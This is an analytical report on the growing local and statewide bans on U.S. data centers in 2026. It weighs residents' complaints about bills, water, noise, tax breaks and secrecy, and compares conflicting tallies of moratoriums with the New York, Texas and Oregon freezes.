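Average residential electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review that Google's philanthropic arm helped fund. The review attributes the increases to several causes that vary by region, including storm repairs, aging equipment and fuel prices. In California, where prices rose most,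 wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kWh. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also finds no single national cause, but it attributes price increases in the PJM grid region to planned data centers.

In Texas, the increase in household electricity costs is still mostly a forecast. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 371 data center projects announced in the state, with 38.9 GW of capacity, by 2030. In its main case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. About two-thirds of that comes from higher wholesale power prices and the rest from new transmission lines.

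Developers are unlikely to build every announced project, but building fewer would not reduce the increase proportionally. With a quarter of the capacity, the wholesale part fell only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents. The total increase rose to 1.87 cents if data centers paid no share of the transmission charges, and fell to 0.92 cents if developers could build gas plants next to the data centers. Those plants would help households across Texas but put exhaust near people who already live beside the data centers.

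The complaint about bills is therefore well supported in PJM and plausible in Texas, but the national evidence through 2024 contradicts it.

### Water

Most arguments about water concern on-site cooling. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat away as it turns to vapor, so the data center must keep replacing it. American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 47 million gallons a day, or roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water systems withdraw.

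Generating electricity for data centers uses far more water than the data centers use themselves. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that this generation had consumed about 211 billion gallons in 2023, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. The power plants may be far from the data center, so the residents who object to a project may not share a river with the plants.

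Project Sail in Georgia would use 300,000 gallons of water a day, enough for about 1,000 households, but its electricity would supply 720,000 households by Local Progress's ratio. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so powering the campus around the clock would evaporate more than 4 million gallons a day at the plant, compared with 100,000 at the campus itself.

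Other projects put much more pressure on local supplies. The largest requests in metro Atlanta are for 9 million gallons a day, about as much as 30,000 households use. Evaporative cooling systems need the most water on hot days, when supplies are often tightest. In a 2024 study, the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more.

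Developers usually reply that closed-loop cooling nearly eliminates the problem of water use. It greatly reduces water use on the site, but it often needs more electricity, which can shift some of the water use to a power plant. Whether a town has good reason to worry depends mainly on the cooling design and its water system's spare capacity. The evidence is weaker for opponents' claim that data centers are a major cause of water shortages nationally.

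### Noise, air pollution and farmland

Many neighbors describe a constant hum from cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night. *AI's Physical Footprint*, a policy brief from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that low-frequency noise from data centers disrupts daily life and creates health risks. The disruption is easier to show than the health effects. Chandler, Arizona, adopted noise rules for data centers in 2022 after years of complaints about one site, but there is much less research on the health of people who live near data centers.

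A data center can comply with a decibel limit and still keep people awake, because the usual scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound. Noise from a single source falls by only about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a 300-foot buffer like Coweta County's gives less protection than it might seem to, especially from a campus with hundreds of fans. Noise is a good reason to object to a data center beside a neighborhood, but not to one a mile from the nearest home.

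**Air pollution.** A data center that takes its power from the grid causes little air pollution on site, except from diesel generators, which operators test regularly and run during outages. On-site gas turbines, by contrast, can run all day and emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde.

The best-known dispute is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data center with gas turbines before it had an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there in 2025, and the county health department then approved a permit for 15. xAI said the turbines were temporary and did not initially need a permit. More such disputes are likely, because many developers cannot connect to the grid as soon as they want. In the cheapest version of the Texas model, developers build gas plants at 44 of the 51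 places where data centers connect to the grid.

Carbon emissions are a more general concern. A Cornell study that Fortune cites estimated that AI growth could add 24 to 44 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, as much as 5 to 10 million cars emit. A local ban has little effect on that total if the developer builds somewhere else.

**Farmland.** Pew found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, Axios reported. That helps explain why farmland became an issue in places like Hill County, Texas. The threat to the national food supply is small, since a thousand campuses the size of Project Sail would cover about 830,000 acres, or 0.1% of American farmland. But a single project can replace several farms in one county, and the land is unlikely to return to farming.

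Many people also value open land whether or not anyone farms it. When Public First polled 2,007 adults in August 2026 about nearby land that had no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supports building more data centers.

### Tax breaks, jobs and secrecy

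**Tax breaks.** Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The exemption is unusually valuable to this industry because equipment is most of a project's cost and operators replace it every few years. At Project Sail, the initial equipment would be worth about ten times as much as the land and buildings.

States have often underestimated how much revenue they lose to tax breaks for data centers. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of that fiscal year's loss from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. The group found at least ten states that were each losing more than $100 million a year. VanderHart (2026) reported that nearly 75% of voters in Oregon, where such tax breaks are common, oppose them.

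Supporters of the tax exemptions reply that the data centers would otherwise go to another state. Virginia's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that had received the state's exemption would not have come without it. If that is right, Virginia would have collected relatively little extra revenue without the exemption. The argument is weaker for the country as a whole, because states are largely competing for data centers that companies would build somewhere anyway.

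The exemptions cost the state sales tax revenue, but the county may still collect a large amount of property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gets more than a third of its general fund revenue from them. A resident may therefore be right that the state gives too much away, even if the project would help the county's budget.

Jobs are the reason people most often give for supporting a local data center, cited by 55% of supporters in Gallup's follow-up survey in April. But a finished data center needs few workers. The Virginia commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. At that ratio of workers to floor space, Project Sail would have about 870 permanent workers, or roughly one per acre.

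Construction employs many more people than that. The commission found that a typical building needs about 1,500 workers at the busiest point, and the work usually lasts 12 to 18 months. Counties that approve one building after another, as those in Northern Virginia have, can keep crews busy for years. Elsewhere, the crews leave when the work ends. Opponents are right that data centers create few permanent jobs for their size and cost, but a town that needs tax revenue more than jobs may still benefit from one.

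Residents objected to secrecy. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who will use a data center or how much power and water it will need. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities he examined had signed such agreements. Companies want secrecy to keep landowners from raising prices and competitors from learning their plans. Some have since promised to stop asking for it.

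Secrecy means that residents may hear about a project only when officials are almost ready to approve it. It also makes later promises about noise or water harder to believe. Third Way, a center-left think tank, found that people do not trust technology companies or government to protect their interests when a data center comes to their town. The complaint about secrecy has strong support and would apply even if the project did no harm.

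### How much of the opposition is about AI

In Gallup's follow-up survey, most opponents of data centers gave local or environmental reasons, and a smaller group mentioned AI. But people do not always know or state their real reasons, so researchers have also looked for less direct evidence of whether opponents are motivated by a dislike of AI rather than by a data center's effects on them.

In a Public First poll, 42% supported and 24% opposed building more data centers in the United States for online banking, video streaming and photo storage. When the purpose was training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% were opposed. The buildings would be much the same, so AI itself seems to account for about nine points of opposition. These questions were about data centers in the country as a whole, and the effect could be larger or smaller for one nearby.

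Comparisons with other facilities also suggest that opposition to data centers is partly about AI. In the Public First poll, 46% opposed a data center in their community and 23% opposed a warehouse, though a warehouse uses far less power. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but judged a data center proposal by their opinion of the AI industry.

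A survey by Harvard's Salata Institute found a smaller difference between facilities. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.57 for car factories, 0.61 for e-commerce warehouses and 0.37 for petrochemical plants. Sixty-six percent of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices.

The Annenberg survey gives the best reason to doubt that distrust of AI is the main cause of the opposition. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Only 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 60% and 64%. If distrust of AI were driving most of the opposition, the gap in opposition should be much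 wider.

Pew found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views, which suggests that many opponents are reacting to what they have heard. That could be about AI, but it could equally be about bills and water. Milltown Partners found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, and Axios took this as a sign that data centers had become a stand-in for wider anger about AI. The figure is weak evidence for that. Most Americans do not live near a large data center, so the number would probably be low among supporters too.

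Distrust of AI therefore probably adds to the opposition but does not explain most of it. It may matter more among committed activists, whose views are hard to separate out in a national poll. Many other people's opposition seems to depend on the terms of the project. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes public opinion as "conditional acceptance shaped by perceived costs, benefits, and local context".

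The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 per resident, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a rough guide at best, but these are far above what developers usually promise. HMC StratCap offered Monterey Park tax revenue of a little over $80 per resident a year, which would take about 120 years to reach $10,000.

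## How the count passed 500 in July 2026, and what it counts

The technology news site The Information counted more than 500 active bans nationwide, temporary and permanent, at the start of August 2026, up from more than 300 in late June. More than 150 towns and counties passed bans in July, many of them in emergency meetings, according to the site's article *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*. The site compiled its tally from thousands of legal documents and local news reports.

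The 300 bans counted in late June and 150 more in July total 450, about 50 short of the published 500. All three numbers are minimums, so rounding could account for part of the gap. Some governments also acted in the last days of June, after the first tally. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium on June 30, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, an article by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment.

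Bans passed in late June probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Heatmap News, which keeps its own list, found nearly 190 new restrictions between June 1 and early August. If Heatmap and The Information were counting roughly the same measures, and 150 of them passed in July, at most about 40 passed in all of June. The rest of the gap is probably older bans that The Information missed in its first count. A small township's moratorium may appear only in its meeting minutes, so a search like this will keep finding old ones.

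The gap may also be wider than 50. Chang described the June tally as covering bans since 2023, which could include some that had ended, while the August total covers only active ones. The growth from 300 to 500 in about five weeks therefore probably overstates how fast bans were spreading. The July figure of 150 is better evidence of the pace because it counts bans by when they passed.

### Rival tallies, from 54 to 530

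Only Heatmap's list is as long as The Information's. According to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*, Heatmap's list had more than 530 local laws restricting data centers, in 42 states, and many local measures are setback, noise or water rules that developers can design around. A list that includes such rules should be much longer than a list of bans. Because the two lists are close in length, I suspect that either Heatmap missed some moratoriums that The Information found, or The Information also counted some restrictions that fall short of a ban.

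The lowest figure is 54, which S&P Global attributed to a July 29 report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The report, *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), is mainly advice on how developers and communities can work together. It draws on roundtables and interviews with more than 150 people from February to June, and the think tank did not set out to track moratoriums.

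The figure of 54 may also have been months old. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a Good Jobs First count of "more than 54 local moratoriums". A tracker run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital had almost the same number in April.

That tracker may be the source of several of the low figures. The Cato Institute wrote that 116 municipalities had moratoriums at the end of June. In July, *Pausing Progress?*, an article in the trade magazine *Engineering Inc.*, gave the tracker's total as 127, up from 116 two weeks earlier, so Cato's number probably came from the tracker too. If so, the low figures come from one list read on different dates and don't confirm one another.

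Interconnected Capital's *US Data Center Moratorium Tracker* (2026) covers bans and moratoriums by cities, counties and states. Its count of active moratoriums rose from 55 in April to 183 in early August, according to Interconnected, the blog of the person who runs the tracker. The blog describes the team as "me and Claude" (Anthropic's AI model). A project that small could easily miss measures that a newsroom would find.

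Readers can also mistake a tracker's total for the number of active bans. In the spring, Deseret News (2026) reported that 69 jurisdictions had active moratoriums, citing Interconnected Capital's list. Tom's Hardware used the same number in a headline, but its article gave 50 active bans and four permanent ones. The other entries were proposals, places still exploring a ban, and expired bans.

The National League of Cities keeps its *Data Center Local Action Tracker* to help officials learn from other places, so it covers zoning standards and development agreements as well as moratoriums. Its figure of at least 76 includes attempts that failed. It also clearly misses a lot, since Route Fifty reported that a Georgia Tech center found almost 40 local governments with moratoriums in Georgia alone.

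GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings, published *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) on September 10 under a headline about 632 jurisdictions that "hit pause". The tracker lists only 270 of them as having adopted a moratorium and 25 as having extended one. The others had introduced a measure or told their staff or lawyers to study one. The company used an AI model to sort the meeting records into these stages, and some jurisdictions seem to appear in more than one stage.

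In the most recent of these tallies, Scripps News counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or a ban (KGTV, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, October 7, 2026).

| Tally | Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, reported by S&P Global | July 29 | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| National League of Cities, reported by Route Fifty | Summer | At least 76 | Moratoriums and bans, including failed attempts |
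| Cato Institute | End of June | 116 | Municipalities with moratoriums |
| Interconnected | Early August | 183 | Active moratoriums |
| GatherGov, reported by Adhikari | September 10 | 295 (632 with proposals and studies) | Jurisdictions that adopted or extended a moratorium since January |
| Scripps News, reported by KGTV | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban |
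| The Information | Start of August | More than 500 | Active temporary and permanent bans |
| Heatmap News, reported by The Next Web | Early August | More than 530 | Local laws that restrict data centers |

The largest total is about ten times the smallest. Definitions account for part of the gap, but the date of the count and the thoroughness of the search seem to matter more. If the 54 was a spring figure from Interconnected Capital's tracker, that tracker's count more than tripled to 183 by early August. The Information searched more widely and found more than 500, nearly three times that number. Counting restrictive laws rather than bans adds only about 30 more.

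Definitions make a bigger difference within a single source. GatherGov's total rises from 295 to 632 when it includes proposals and studies, and to 1,030 when it includes every jurisdiction where a moratorium came up at a public meeting.

Whether a place counts also depends on the counting rule. Coweta County, Georgia, replaced its moratorium with rules in December 2025, so it belongs on a list of every moratorium since 2023 but not on a list of active bans. Heatmap could also count the county's 300-foot buffer as a restrictive law. Rio Grande County, Colorado, passed a one-year moratorium and a separate ban on hyperscale data centers in the same action, so it could count as one place or two bans. The Next Web reported The Information's 500 bans as 500 jurisdictions, which may be slightly too many for this reason.

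The Information's total is probably more accurate than the lower ones. GatherGov counted 295, but it monitors only roughly 9,700 cities and counties and misses thousands of towns and townships. Most of the measures counted are pauses, so calling them "bans" can mislead.

### Where the bans fell

Most of the bans were in the Midwest and South in both June and August, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. GatherGov's state figures only partly match this. Georgia had the most jurisdictions that had adopted or were formally considering a moratorium, with 45. North Carolina had 39, Florida 37 and Wisconsin 36, but New Jersey, which is in neither region, had 33.

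Florida had almost no discussion of moratoriums a few months earlier. Many of the places that later considered them were in adjacent counties. In Gilchrist County, commissioners cited the permanent ban in nearby Jackson County and asked their attorney to explore something similar. GatherGov found 88 jurisdictions nationally where officials or residents had cited another place's moratorium as a model or a reason to act.

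In July, places with established technology industries also passed moratoriums. On July 27, the Portland suburb of Hillsboro became the first place in Oregon to pass one, S&P Global reported. In Maryland, Montgomery County approved an 18-month pause and Prince George's County approved a two-year one. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose its own freeze.

Both Republican-run and Democratic-run places passed bans, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of The Information's analysis. The concentration of bans in the Midwest and South is weak evidence of a Republican lean, because counties and cities in the same state often vote differently. Charlotte, North Carolina, one of the larger cities to act, is mostly Democratic, and its council voted unanimously in June for a 150-day pause.

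Hundreds of local groups had formed against data centers, and opponents held a nationwide protest on July 18, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The protest may have encouraged some councils to act, but many of July's moratoriums were probably already on their way to a vote by then. It is better evidence of local campaigns becoming a national movement than of what caused July's moratoriums.

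A photograph with Aton's article shows people waving signs at one of the demonstrations, in Imperial, California. Imperial County had a one-year moratorium, which the developer of what would be the state's largest data center was challenging in court.

### Why so many governments met in emergency sessions

An ordinary zoning change usually requires public notice and hearings, which can take weeks or months. During that time a developer can file an application and perhaps gain vested rights under the old rules. An emergency moratorium prevents this. In September the village council of McDonald, Ohio, passed a one-year emergency moratorium a day after a developer presented plans for eight to 12 data center buildings on a former steel mill site, according to *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on local decisions (Urbano 2026).

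California law lets a city adopt a 45-day urgency moratorium and extend it to a total of about two years while it writes new rules. Monterey Park's first moratorium was for 45 days. In a national total, a moratorium that short counts the same as a two-year halt.

Passing a moratorium quickly carries legal risk. The Imperial County developer argues that an emergency ordinance requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition alone does not amount to one. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm its moratorium would prevent, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Adhikari writes that a court reportedly invalidated the moratorium afterward.

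The argument may be weaker against a town like McDonald, which faces a specific project, than against one where no developer has shown interest. Many places now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch (2026) described this as a new phase in data center politics in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, a newsletter on the political risks that projects face.

### How long the bans last

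Most moratoriums last six to 18 months, and the most common initial term is 12 months, according to Adhikari. In April, most lasted six to 12 months, according to a Deseret News report based on Interconnected Capital's list. This suggests that newer moratoriums are somewhat longer, although the two figures come from different lists. The moratoriums in Urbano's briefing for September 14 to 18 ranged from 120 days in Woodburn, Oregon, to 18 months in Lima, Ohio.

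Few of the bans seem to be permanent. Interconnected Capital's April list had four permanent bans among 54 active measures, and the National League of Cities found three among 76 attempts. If those shares, 4% to 7%, held for The Information's total of 500, about 20 to 40 would be permanent, but this estimate is rough because both samples are small and incomplete.

Permanent bans became more common over the summer. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers when its council voted 4 to 3 in June to exclude them from every zoning district. In September, Woodford County became the first in Kentucky with a permanent ban.

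Adhikari argues that places facing an application are more likely to pass a permanent ban, while those acting in advance tend to choose a pause. Monterey Park fits this pattern, but San Marcos fits it only partly. Developers had proposed at least two data centers just outside San Marcos, in unincorporated Hays County, but none inside the city. The city's ban does not apply to those projects, and Texas counties have very little power to stop them.

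### Five hundred bans among 38,700 local governments

The Census Bureau counted about 3,000 county governments, 19,500 municipalities, and 16,200 towns and townships in the United States in 2022. Five hundred bans would cover about 1.3% of them. Leaving out towns and townships would raise the share to 2.2%, but they are many of the governments that pass bans.

This percentage is a poor measure of how much the bans restrict construction. It counts a village the same as a county with a million residents, although a county's moratorium usually applies only to land outside its cities. Most of the 38,700 governments also have no site with the land and power that a hyperscale developer needs. A ban in one of the few places with such a site could matter more than 50 bans elsewhere, so the percentage could understate the bans' importance.

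Many of the bans cover places where no one is trying to build. Woodburn had no pending applications when it passed its moratorium, and neither did Foley, Alabama, or Escondido, California. Other moratoriums exempt the project that made data centers a local issue. Lima's does not apply to the Google data center already under construction, and the one in Statesville, North Carolina, exempts a Compass project that is under way.

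The bans also vary widely in the size of data center they cover. Santa Fe County first considered a 100 MW threshold for its moratorium but lowered it to 1 MW after public testimony. La Crosse County, Wisconsin, set its limit at 2 MW, and Montgomery County's is 25 MW. A 20 MW data center would therefore be illegal in Santa Fe and La Crosse counties but legal in Montgomery County, yet each county adds one to the total.

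Comparing the bans with actual projects is more informative than counting them. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 moratoriums and found that most don't cover the sites or permits of nearby projects, or don't overlap with their timelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The number of bans is better evidence of how many local officials felt they had to respond to the opposition than of how many projects were affected.

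### The count after July

Mentions of moratoriums in city and county meetings rose every month through August, according to GatherGov, from about 100 a month in early 2026 to more than 800 over the summer. But governments may have passed them more slowly after July. Urbano's weekly briefing lists nine approvals for September 14 to 18, one of them by a planning commission. That rate would be about 40 a month, compared with more than 150 in July. The briefing probably misses many small towns, so the real slowdown may have been smaller.

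Some governments considered moratoriums and rejected them. In September the town board of Massena, New York, rejected one, which cleared the way for a 400 MW project. GatherGov found nine jurisdictions that had rejected proposals in 2026, including Cheyenne, Little Rock and Tallahassee. Local totals remain hard to compare. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported on October 22 that California had at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, but that number includes both measures that had passed and measures that were only proposed.

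The Scripps figure of nearly 500 appears to be the newest national total. It is slightly lower than The Information's from two months earlier, but the difference does not show that the number of bans fell, because Scripps counted communities and The Information counted bans. New moratoriums may also have roughly offset those that ended, or Scripps may have missed some.

Many moratoriums eventually end. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open dataset, listed 222 local measures in April. Fifty of them, about a quarter of those adopted, had expired or been replaced or rescinded. The dataset also covers solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, so the share for data centers alone could differ. By September, GatherGov had found only five data center moratoriums that governments repealed in 2026 and three that they let expire. Most of the moratoriums on its list were less than a year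 old, and many had not yet reached their end dates.

Lawsuits ended some moratoriums early. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued. After Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium, a developer dropped its $100 million suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. In North Carolina, a company is suing Chatham County over a planned 750 MW data center. The company says it spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit that confirmed the zoning allowed the project.

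Other moratoriums end because officials have finished writing their rules, as in Social Circle, Georgia. The total of active bans then falls by one, but building does not necessarily become easier, because the new rules may be strict enough to keep developers away. WilmerHale advises developers that these rules may matter more than the pause itself.

Renewals keep the total up without adding new places. GatherGov found that 25 jurisdictions had extended a moratorium by early September and reported that officials increasingly approve extensions routinely, without debate. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium through March 2027. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 on November 9 to keep its moratorium until June 30, 2027.

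Many more of these decisions are due soon. A six-month moratorium passed in July 2026 expires in January 2027, and a one-year moratorium passed that month expires in July 2027. Unless new places keep passing bans at about the July rate, the total will depend on how many governments do what Edmond did.

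## Statewide freezes in New York, Texas and Oregon, July to October 2026

Between July and October 2026, the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon ordered state agencies to withhold approvals that data centers need. These freezes applied statewide, but none of them banned construction outright.

| Order | Date in 2026 | What the state stops approving | Size of data center | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
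| New York, Executive Order 62 | July 14 | Discretionary environmental permits | 50 MW or more | When a state study is complete |
| Texas audit | August 3 | Grid connections | Any | When the audit is complete |
| Oregon state land order | September 8 | Sales, leases and easements on state property | Any | July 1, 2027 |
| Texas permit freeze | September 21 | Air and stormwater permits | Any | Lifted in mid-November |
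| Oregon permit freeze | October 9 | Air and water pollution permits | Any | July 1, 2027 |

### New York

New York's legislature acted first. On June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports that the vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower halt, Executive Order 62.

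Her order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that could use 50 MW or more. A permit is discretionary if the agency can refuse it or attach conditions after reviewing the project. Registrations and general permits, which carry the same standard terms for everyone, remain available. The threshold is based on how much power the building could draw, so a developer can't avoid the freeze by promising to use less, but could by designing a 49 MW building. The order cites nearly 12 GW of requests waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

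The order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It runs until the Department of Public Service completes a generic environmental impact statement, which studies the effects of a whole industry rather than one project. The Next Web reported that the freeze lasts a year, which is Hochul's estimate. The state's best-known study of this kind, on fracking for natural gas, lasted from 2008 to 2015. New York withheld permits during the study and banned fracking when it ended.

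The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. That includes quantum computing facilities and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's universities, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The order also exempts any project whose permit application the state had declared complete before the order took effect.

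Local approvals continue during New York's freeze. A developer can still ask a town for a rezoning, and one that already has its state permits can keep building, so the freeze is not a ban on data center construction.

The order's legal basis is both the governor's control of state agencies and the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* describes the order as a temporary pause in certain approvals while agencies evaluate the industry's impacts.

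### Texas

Texas has far more proposed data center development to stop than New York. Data centers account for about 90% of 474 GW of new requests for power from the state's grid, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is around 427 GW, about 35 times New York's queue and several times Texas's record peak demand, though many of these data centers will never be built.

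In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was telling regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Texas then imposed two separate freezes.

On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to verify every data center project seeking a connection. No project could move forward until they finished, and ERCOT would refuse to connect any developer that failed to comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The audit covered power and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbors. ERCOT suspended notices, planned for August 7, that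 would have classified large power users for its next round of grid studies.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, already gave the regulators some authority. According to the law firm Troutman, it imposes disclosure rules on users of 75 MW or more and requires them to cut their demand in some circumstances. But in July the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had asked the Legislature for more power over the industry, so the existing law may not have supported everything Abbott wanted.

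The audit also had a large gap. TechSpot reported that it exempted projects that bring their own power, because they don't need a grid connection. Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a fellow Republican, called the directive "all hat and no cattle".

On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). In his letter, he wrote that data centers had to complete the ERCOT audit and another by the state's water planning board, and that "until they do, TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects."

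This order mattered more because it also affected data centers with on-site power. TCEQ issues the air permits for gas-fired power plants and diesel generators, and the stormwater permits that large sites need before clearing land (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). A developer could avoid the August audit by building a gas plant next to the data center, but after September 21 it couldn't get a new air permit for the plant. Developers waiting for a grid connection couldn't get new stormwater permits to start preparing their sites in the meantime.

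The 7.65 GW complex that Texas had already permitted in Pecos County shows how much power can bypass the grid. Amazon is backing its gas plant to supply one data center campus, The Next Web reported. The permits allow 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, enough to make it the most polluting power plant in the country. The August audit would not have stopped a second project like it.

Texas kept permitting data centers at first. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions after Abbott's order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. At least six were new stormwater permits, which TCEQ then suspended. The agency still had to work out which of its many routine permits were for data centers. It shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that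 its staff could review each one.

TCEQ resumed its reviews in mid-November, less than eight weeks after the freeze began and shortly after Governor Abbott lost reelection. The governor's office had told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but did not plan to report its full findings until December 10, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

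Abbott had justified the freeze by saying that TCEQ would need to consider information from the audit in future permits. Public Citizen complained that the agency had resumed without publishing the results or explaining how it would use them. The complaint seems fair, because TCEQ resumed about four weeks before ERCOT was due to report.

### Oregon

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, a Democrat, began with state-owned land. She cancelled the sale of about 32 acres in Salem for a data center. On September 8 she told every state agency to stop work on unapproved data center requests for sales, leases, easements and land-use permits on state property. The pause runs through July 1, 2027, unless she or the legislature acts sooner, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office.

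Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) quoted Kotek as saying that Oregon "cannot be a cheap date for data centers". But information from her office later indicated that no state agency was considering state land for a data center, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). Two days after the order, OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reported that local officials in Eastern Oregon, where most of the state's largest data centers are, didn't expect her push to slow expansion much.

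In a second, much stronger order on October 9, Kotek told the Department of Environmental Quality to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most hyperscale data centers can't be built without these permits, even on private land, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

She also stopped the department from processing city and county requests to change or renew wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Otherwise, a developer could have done without its own discharge permit by sending used cooling water to a city's sewers.

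The order may delay a hyperscale data center that Amazon plans in Boardman, on the Columbia River. The department was still reviewing the project's air permit when the freeze began. Amazon said the freeze would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, and halt billions of dollars in planned investment. Those losses would last only if Amazon took the projects elsewhere. If the freeze ends on time, the company will have waited less than nine months.

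Kotek has repeatedly said she has no authority to impose a statewide moratorium without the legislature, and The Corvallis Advocate noted that the October order effectively imposes one anyway. Her legal position depends on the difference between forbidding construction, which would require a new law, and telling her own agency to put permits on hold. A committee she appointed is due to make its final recommendations by the end of 2026, in time for the legislative session beginning in January.

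### Why one state freeze can outweigh hundreds of local bans

New York has about 1,500 cities, towns and villages. A developer rejected by one can try another, but can't avoid Executive Order 62 by moving within the state, because the same state department issues the permits everywhere.

The town board in Massena, New York, rejected a moratorium, but the 400 MW project there still has to wait for any discretionary state permit it needs unless it is exempt or had a complete application by July 14.

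A state freeze can also stop projects where local governments have little power to block them. Abbott's September order covered all 254 Texas counties, including Hill County, which had repealed its own moratorium.

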